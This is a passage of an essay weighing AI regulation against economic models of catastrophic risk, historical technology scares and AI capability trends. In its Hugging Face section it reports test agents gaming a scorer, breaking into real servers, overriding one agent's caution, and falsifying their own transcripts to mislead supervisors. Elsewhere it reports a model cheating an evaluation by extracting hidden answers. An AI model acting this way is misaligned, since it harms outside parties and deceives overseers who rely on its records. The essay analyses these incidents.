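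Alexander's 20% and 50% are hard to compare. The 20% is a chance that AI destroys the world, while the 50% includes a decline from which countries might recover, and most people would regard the first as far worse. A short delay also exposes society to only a small part of the century's risk. If the risks are spread evenly over 100 years, a 50% risk comes to about 3.4% over five years, and Ord's 1 in 30 for germs comes to about 0.17%. On Alexander's figures, if decline is treated as equally bad as extinction, a five-year delay would need to lower the risk from AI by at least 3.4 percentage points to make up for the other dangers it prolonged. On Ord's figure, a reduction of about 0.17 points would be enough.

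Even the 3.4% is probably too high for the next five years, because Alexander expects most of these problems to take a few generations to become critical. He says short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well, and he doesn't use the 50% to oppose all delay. The risks of having no AI are a serious objection to a permanent ban but a fairly weak one to a brief delay, unless the delay is likely to become permanent.

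### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everybody. People should keep using it until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, because government agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people become richer, v rises, since they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money.

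If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should keep using the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, measured by γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never start. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", so the lesson is that the answer depends heavily on them.

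In a second model, society runs the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives Jones's figures for the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in different cases.

| Value of γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
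| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing is already near its limit. Halving the death rate is worth much more, since it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value as extra goods do. It makes little difference to an individual whether AI or cancer causes their death.

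So the case for taking the risk depends mainly on whether AI would make people live much longer. If it would only make them richer, a person with γ of 2 or 3 should refuse any risk above about 2–5%, and Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 0.02 would be about right. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That is too much to accept for 10% growth alone, but well below the 26–29% that would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

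As in the drug calculation, the number of people cancels out. Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse and might accept less risk than his tables allow.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This calculation holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births instead, and doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%. Because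 the result depends so heavily on the assumption about births, it isn't much of a guide to policy.

For regulation, the biggest limitation of both models is that they leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Suppose his second model is extended to allow a five-year delay, with γ at 2 and with AI bringing 10% growth and halving the death rate, which are assumptions favourable to gambling. If the risk today is 10%, adopting AI at once is better than never adopting it, but waiting five years is better still if the risk falls below about 7.6% in that time. If the risk today is 5%, it would have to fall to about 2.1% to justify waiting, because people would go on dying at the old rate during the delay. A fall from 5% to 4%, as in the forum post, would not be enough, but it would be if AI didn't lengthen lives.

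In *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of the model, Tom Houlden also looks for the best length of pause. A coding error affected his published table, and in August 2025 he reported that, with the code corrected, some pause is optimal under certain assumptions.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government that allows AI can still pay to make it safer, or make developers pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much that safety would be worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

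In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP, and in most of them at least 1% is justified, even without counting future generations. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

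These results make it harder to call an AI rule overregulation merely because it is expensive. If the risk is near 1% and a rule reduces it as effectively as Jones assumes, the rule would be good value even at tens of billions of dollars a year. But the effectiveness figures are guesses, and much of the extra money spent on American reactors went on rework and waiting, which made nobody safer. In some of Jones's calculations, the best amount to spend is nothing, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

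## Is AI a special case, or is that said of every feared technology?

Most of the calculations about catastrophe depend on its probability, which can be estimated in two ways. One is to infer that the fear of AI is probably exaggerated because many fears of reactors, recombinant DNA and engineered crops were. The other is to examine what AI itself could do. Alexander defends the second way in Astral Codex Ten with an extreme example. If Osama bin Laden were starting a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could argue that shutting down progress out of exaggerated fear has killed more people than progress has, but it would still be right to shut down his laboratory.

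Alexander thinks that other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, while a faulty AI might hide its faults. He then acknowledges that opponents of every technology may have some story about why theirs is the exception. He doesn't resolve this doubt, and moves on to his betting argument.

### How to combine the record with the particulars

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, lets a forecaster use both:

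odds after = odds before × (how often dangerous technologies show this evidence ÷ how often false alarms show it)

Suppose 2 in every 100 feared technologies turn out as bad as people feared. If some piece of evidence about AI is ten times as common among the dangerous technologies as among the false alarms, it raises the probability that AI is one of the dangerous ones from 2% to about 17%. If the evidence is equally common among both, the probability stays at 2%. Almost every feared technology has had a frightening story attached, so a story about AI should raise the probability only if it contains something that false alarms usually lack.

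The record is limited evidence when the feared outcome is global ruin. No technology has yet destroyed humanity, but if people had feared 50 technologies and survived them all, the true risk from each could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is close to the median risk that AI researchers gave in the survey mentioned earlier. The record may be even weaker evidence, because no one would have survived to record such a catastrophe.

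Some past warnings that a technology was a special case were correct. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb. He claimed, correctly, that this branch of physics was unlike the others, and he urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success.

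### What exactly would be different about AI?

Alexander exaggerates how predictably other technologies fail. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons, which are on his own list of mistakes, partly because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. Chemists realised only decades later, in 1974, that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the planet from ultraviolet light. Thalidomide seemed harmless to most adults who took it. So delayed harm and even global harm are not unique to AI.

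Passing a safety test by cheating isn't new either. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. But engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could find it by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Alexander fears that an AI system could learn to do something similar against its developers' wishes. Evidence about AI has to support this narrower claim, which is a much better candidate for a real exception than "AI could do great harm" or "AI could spread everywhere".

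### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

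In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause was voluntary, but researchers generally respected it.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the suspected danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. For riskier experiments they also wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed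 guidelines.

Some critics thought the guidelines far too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that people could stop splitting the atom, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". Much like Alexander, he claimed that the technology he feared was an exception, and he too used nuclear technology as the ordinary case. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

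Biologists then tested the fear and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. They also exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and later exempted most experiments. Human insulin made by bacteria became available to patients in 1982. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

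James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Yet the pause did little harm. The conference took place seven months after the letter and the guidelines followed 16 months later, with some work continuing in the meantime. The rules then loosened as evidence came in, the opposite of a regulatory ratchet. It probably helped that the feared accident had definite steps (escape, survival in the gut, infection) and that biologists could test each step cheaply in animals or volunteers.

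Fears about genetic engineering proved wrong for gut bacteria but not for every use of the technique. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus let it kill even some vaccinated mice. Much of the worry about engineered organisms is now about deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers left off the agenda.

### Taleb's case against engineered crops

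Nearly 40 years after Asilomar, Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, argued with Rupert Read and other colleagues that engineered genes really were an exception. Their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguishes harm that stays local from *ruin*, which spreads through a whole system and can't be undone.

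Their reasoning starts from repeated exposure, as Alexander's ten gambles do. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time, the total chance passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures and keeps rising towards certainty. So a society that keeps accepting such risks because each one is small will eventually be ruined. They also treat ruin as an infinite loss that no benefit can balance, which creates the same problem with tiny probabilities as the betting argument.

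To avoid banning everything, they limit the principle to risks that are both systemic and *fat-tailed*, meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the ordinary ones combined. Wealth is fat-tailed, while human weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. They argue that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so ordinary variation is safe enough.

They put nuclear power outside the principle, at least on a small scale. An accident can be terrible, but researchers have studied radiation extensively and the damage from local use is far from global, so governments can weigh costs against benefits. They do think that nuclear power in large quantities might qualify. Engineered crops, in their view, qualify even in small amounts, for several reasons:

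- The crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two.
- Almost everyone eats them, since in 2014 nearly 90% of American maize and 94% of American soya was engineered.
- Farmers plant the same varieties over enormous areas.
- Traditional breeding let bad variations die out locally over generations, while engineers can spread a new gene around the world before anyone has seen its slow effects.

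They compare using the crops to prevent famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

Biologists objected mostly to the claim that spreading leads to ruin. The Parrott Lab, a plant laboratory at the University of Georgia, replied that no crop variety has ever been suited to grow everywhere, that adapting one to a new region takes far more genes than could plausibly spread by accident, and that most plant diseases are also confined to particular conditions. A conventionally bred plant could in theory cause the same disaster. This reply addresses a worldwide crop failure but barely covers slow effects on health.

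A 2014 blog post, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, accepts much of the mathematics in Taleb's argument but calls the argument "biologically naive". The post considers invasive species far riskier than engineered crops, and argues that even when they devastate an ecosystem, the ecosystem settles into a new balance. It adds that banning the crops has risks too, since farmers would have to feed billions of people in other ways.

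The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated difference in health risk between the engineered crops then on sale and conventionally bred ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that the engineered crops had caused environmental problems, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. It declined to make sweeping statements about engineered crops as a class, whereas Taleb's argument depends on treating them as a single class.

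In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and his co-authors replied to a biologist that the details of genetics are as irrelevant to their argument as carpentry is to the odds at roulette. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) liked this line and was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective. The reply works against someone who says that the crops must be safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. But it doesn't help decide which technologies the argument applies to, because whether an engineered gene can spread and do unlimited damage depends on plant biology.

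The same response cites a National Academies ranking of 12 breeding techniques by how likely they are to cause unintended genetic changes. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering, which supports Taleb. But the riskiest was mutation breeding, which uses radiation or chemicals and is treated as conventional in most countries, and one form of engineering ranked as safer than ordinary crossing. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the order might differ for ecological effects. They may be right, but the ranking suggests that whether a crop was engineered is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

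The criteria in the 2014 paper also give no clear answer for AI, which the paper does not discuss. AI companies release a model worldwide within days, much as seed companies spread a new gene. But AI companies also train models gradually and release improved versions in small steps, and Taleb and his co-authors praise the internet and phone apps for growing in small, tested steps.

### What happened at Hugging Face

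The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better evidence about AI than a general category is, because people have read the agents' own records. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible.

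OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents could install software through a shared service, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

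The agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Most of their joint effort went into fooling that program. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about how the program worked, and the agents weren't trying to harm the company. They used leaked passwords and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data. The program didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

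One agent's reasoning shows how the group could override an individual's caution. The agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents left the board because they judged the attack unethical.

### Did the agents hide what they did?

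AI is partly a special case. The evidence comes closest to Alexander's fear in the agents' handling of their own transcripts, the records that a supervisor would read. The agents researched how to alter these transcripts and found a way to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran. METR found such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

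OpenAI also missed things that weren't hidden. An agent left the first message in May, 68 days before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. One OpenAI team had seen messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what the messages meant. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own models four days after Hugging Face announced it.

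Other evidence suggests supervisors could have caught the agents. The agents described their plans openly in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, running the model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Both results come from OpenAI alone, and confirming them was outside METR's remit.

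METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier training runs in which the behaviour began were out of scope. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

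There have been other incidents besides the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many agents were running and how many incidents went unnoticed.

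OpenAI also says that its newer Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and Critical is the top level on its scale of dangerous abilities. The rating describes what a model could do if someone directed it to or if it went wrong, not how likely either is. OpenAI designs the scale and applies it to its own products.

### How far this is from a global catastrophe

The break-in was serious for two companies but, as far as anyone has reported, injured nobody. The agents interfered with each other's work, kept pursuing a test score, and largely stopped when their runs ended. OpenAI does not report any agent copying a model to outside computers to keep it running beyond the company's control. A global catastrophe would require that or something like it, plus a goal that conflicted with human survival and the means to defeat people trying hard to stop it. The incident gave no evidence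 of such a goal or such means.

But the incident did show software breaking out of its test environment, organising itself and falsifying some records, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot". It contradicts the idea that a faulty AI just stops working, as a faulty aeroplane engine might. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because such an incident could easily happen in a world where developers later fix the problem. If it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, a forecaster who started at 2% should move to about 6%. The factor of three is a guess, but anyone who thinks the incident changes nothing is assuming a factor of one, and anyone who thinks it settles the matter is assuming a very large one.

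### What an analogy can establish

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons, arms control and power. She searched academic databases and the web in English and kept only works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. This method favours authors who already thought the comparison useful, so the review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads them.

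Many critics reject the analogy between AI and nuclear technology because AI is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity. It gives people precise terms for strategic problems, draws attention to policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too.

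None of these uses produces a probability. Hatz notes that we can't rerun history with governments choosing differently, that a lesson may rest on a single case, and that the surviving records can be biased. A comparison can therefore show that something is possible and suggest where to look for it, but predicting that it will happen again requires showing that the same cause is present. American reactors became more expensive partly because rules changed during construction, and a law that changed the required safety tests while a company was training a model could waste money in the same way. However, that people exaggerated the danger of reactors doesn't show that they are exaggerating the danger of AI, because nothing about a reactor explains how an AI agent will behave.

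### Tests for a claim of exception

The earlier cases suggest some questions to ask anyone who says that a technology is unlike the others.

1. **Is there a definite sequence of events that leads to the harm?** Berg's critics had one. Alexander's has a clear beginning, in which a faulty system passes its tests and spreads, but the steps from there to global catastrophe are vaguer.
2. **Would the same argument have condemned technologies that turned out well?** "It spreads and nobody can recall it" would have condemned the bacteria that now make insulin. "It can falsify the records that its supervisors rely on" would not.
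3. **What evidence would change the claimant's mind?** Taleb and his co-authors explicitly refuse to count a lack of observed harm, and they ask for near-certainty about safety that no trial could provide. Alexander's claim risks the same problem if people treat every well-behaved AI as one that is hiding something. It becomes testable if researchers plant faults in a model and see whether other people can find them.
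4. **Is the evidence as large as the claim?** The Hugging Face attack supports an exception for agents that can defeat their containment. It doesn't yet support one for every AI product, or a confident prediction of extinction.
5. **Does the proposed rule address the exceptional part?** If the worry is that agents evade their tests, then isolation, monitoring and outside investigation address it directly. A licence that depends on passing a test might not, since the test is what a deceptive system would defeat.

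People who say that AI is an ordinary technology should answer the third question too. An agent that broke out while running with its normal safeguards, and whose written reasoning gave no hint of it, would be strong evidence against their view. If developers fixed the faults exposed in July and similar agents then stayed within their limits when outsiders tested them, that would be evidence that AI is an ordinary technology.

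## Does the speed of AI development weaken or strengthen the case for strict rules?

Outside tests can show whether AI agents stay within their limits, but testing takes time, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. This could weaken the case for strict rules, because few people would still use a model by the time a slow review of it ended. It could also strengthen the case, because harm may spread before anyone writes a rule against it.

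### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

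The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

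The longest estimates are also the least reliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the researchers could not determine its limit. In May 2026 METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

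Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated such attempts.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures progress by combining scores on many tests into one index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that this index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The article also gives OpenAI's figures for real research work, which show its agents now completing 46% of tasks that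 would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October.

On those figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on real work tasks that are only a few hours long, perhaps a tenth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He has a good case about what agents can do now, but OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in about seven months, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

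Progress inside one company may be faster than the public record suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can't check the explanation for this speedup because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

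### What happens during a twelve-month review

If the time horizon doubles every d months, then during a review of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that the newest AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a twelve-month review. It grows about tenfold if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about 3.3-fold if it is the older figure of seven months.

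The table applies the four-month figure to the approval times in the earlier cases. For comparison, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not use it to verify compliance with any safety threshold.

| Process | Time | Growth in AI's time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | 8% |
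| FDA review of an urgent drug | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| FDA review of an ordinary drug | 10 months | 5.7 times |
| Hypothetical twelve-month AI review | 12 months | 8 times |
| Combined licence for a US reactor, by Kratsios's account | 48–60 months | 4,096–32,768 times |

The last row is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. A working week multiplied by 4,096 is about 80 years of one person's work, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far. Extrapolating over the ten or more years of the whole drug process, or the 13 years it takes to develop an engineered crop, would produce even less meaningful numbers.

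Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's time horizon. A model that can work eight times as long may be hardly more dangerous if it is writing spreadsheets, but far more dangerous if it can now finish a cyberattack that it previously had to abandon.

### The case against strict rules

A frontier model may be obsolete by the time a regulator finishes reviewing it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a set of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. A twelve-month review that began when GPT-6 Astra launched would have had more than nine months left when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Drug regulators rarely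 have this problem, because a drug approved after a ten-month review is usually still among the best treatments available.

Delay also does more harm when a technology improves quickly. Suppose every model has to wait twelve months and the reviews run side by side, so the public is always one year behind. If the yearly value of AI grows by 10% a year, the public loses about 9% of that value to the delay. If the value doubles every year, the public loses half of it, and the amount lost grows each month.

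Meanwhile the developer could keep using the new model internally. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were helping its researchers build newer ones. A rule that covered only public release would therefore widen the gap between the models companies have and those available to everyone else. It would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came from models in an internal test. A review that covered internal use would address both problems, but it would be much more expensive because it would slow research as well as sales.

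Rules fixed early may also suit later models badly. METR published its time-horizon method in March 2025, and 14 months later the best models exceeded the range its tasks could measure. If Congress had tied licences to that test, the law would have been out of date almost as soon as companies had learned to comply with it. Congress could instead let an agency update the tests, but developers would then face changing requirements, as reactor builders did in the 1970s.

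Changes to requirements should do less damage in AI, though. When nuclear rules changed, American utilities had to rebuild half-finished plants. An AI regulator could apply a new test only from the next model onwards, which may be just months away.

### The case for strict rules

Courts, insurers and legislators mostly respond to harm after it has happened. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and claims caused by last year's models may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's. A court may take years to decide who was responsible for an accident, and by then the developer could have replaced the model several times. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research acted unusually quickly, but it still took 23 months to get from their first letter to detailed federal guidelines. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow more than fiftyfold in that time.

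The time available to check that a new model is safe could also shrink with each generation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes *recursive self-improvement*, a loop that worries many researchers. If AI does more of the work of building the next model, that model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the one after it.

Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR's best guess for October was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also found that human researchers were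 still in control, so AI was not yet improving itself without them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His statement is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic, since it could encourage tighter control of his own company.

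Fast development therefore makes slow approval more harmful and slow liability less useful. It favours checks that can keep up, such as short reviews, continuous monitoring and prompt incident reports. The pre-1962 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to review a drug, which is only half the time AI takes to double. But that law also approved drugs automatically if the FDA did not act in time, which would be dangerous for a model that testers had not finished examining.

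### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) identifies conditions under which society should adopt a technology later because it grows faster. In its model, an economy's many sectors all start with an old technology, and a planner chooses when each should switch to a new one that improves faster.

The new technology has a probability μ of turning out to have many harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate λ per year. A sector using the technology when disaster strikes has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage every year in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

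In the numerical example, the probability that the technology can cause a disaster, μ, starts at 20%. If it can, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it. Yearly damage is then between one and five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

For that example, a sector should switch when

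N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and δ is the damage relative to output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

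The surprising result comes from the last term, which represents damage. With ρ at 4%, raising g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks ρ − g_N from 1.4% to 0.2%, which makes this term seven times as large. Damage grows with the technology, so getting stuck with a fast-growing one is much worse. In the example, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

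Faster growth also reduces the share of the total benefit lost by waiting. A ten-year wait gives up about 13% of the new technology's discounted output at the lower growth rate and only about 2% at the higher one. This applies when a sector waits and then gets the latest version. If a review keeps the public permanently a year behind, the loss rises as growth speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a better argument for limiting where people use AI than for licensing every model. Private firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes they switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company may profit from AI that spreads disinformation even though the damage to democracy could be disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax use according to the damage it might do, or bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until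 the risk looks low enough. They assume that the technology keeps improving while sectors wait, so their result doesn't cover a rule that slows invention itself.

It could fail in several ways:

- **The damage may be small.** If damage is less than what a sector gains from the technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They add that any chance of large damage still lengthens the best delay.
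- **Society may be able to switch back.** If η is zero, the right side of the condition disappears, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.
- **Growth may be too fast for the mathematics.** The growth rates here describe economic output, not test scores, and the new technology's rate has to stay below ρ or its total value becomes infinite. The model can't say what to do about the 10% growth in Jones's examples.
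- **Waiting may teach nothing.** In the model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes that last assumption, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only through use.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3 in each period it is used. Without learning, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. But if using it fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can stop, they should try it whenever the chance is below one in two, because they risk only one bad period and will know the answer before the second. If they can't stop, Gans finds that someone optimistic about AI should slow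 down, while someone pessimistic may still want to adopt a little to learn about it.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Developers can learn in a sealed test whether agents try to escape, but some effects appear only in use. Gans's example is education, where AI may demotivate students at first and later give them better ways to learn. No laboratory test could show whether that will happen. His argument is therefore strong against a long review of classroom chatbots, but weak against a long review of models that can attack hospitals. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for further work.

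### Fast invention and slow adoption

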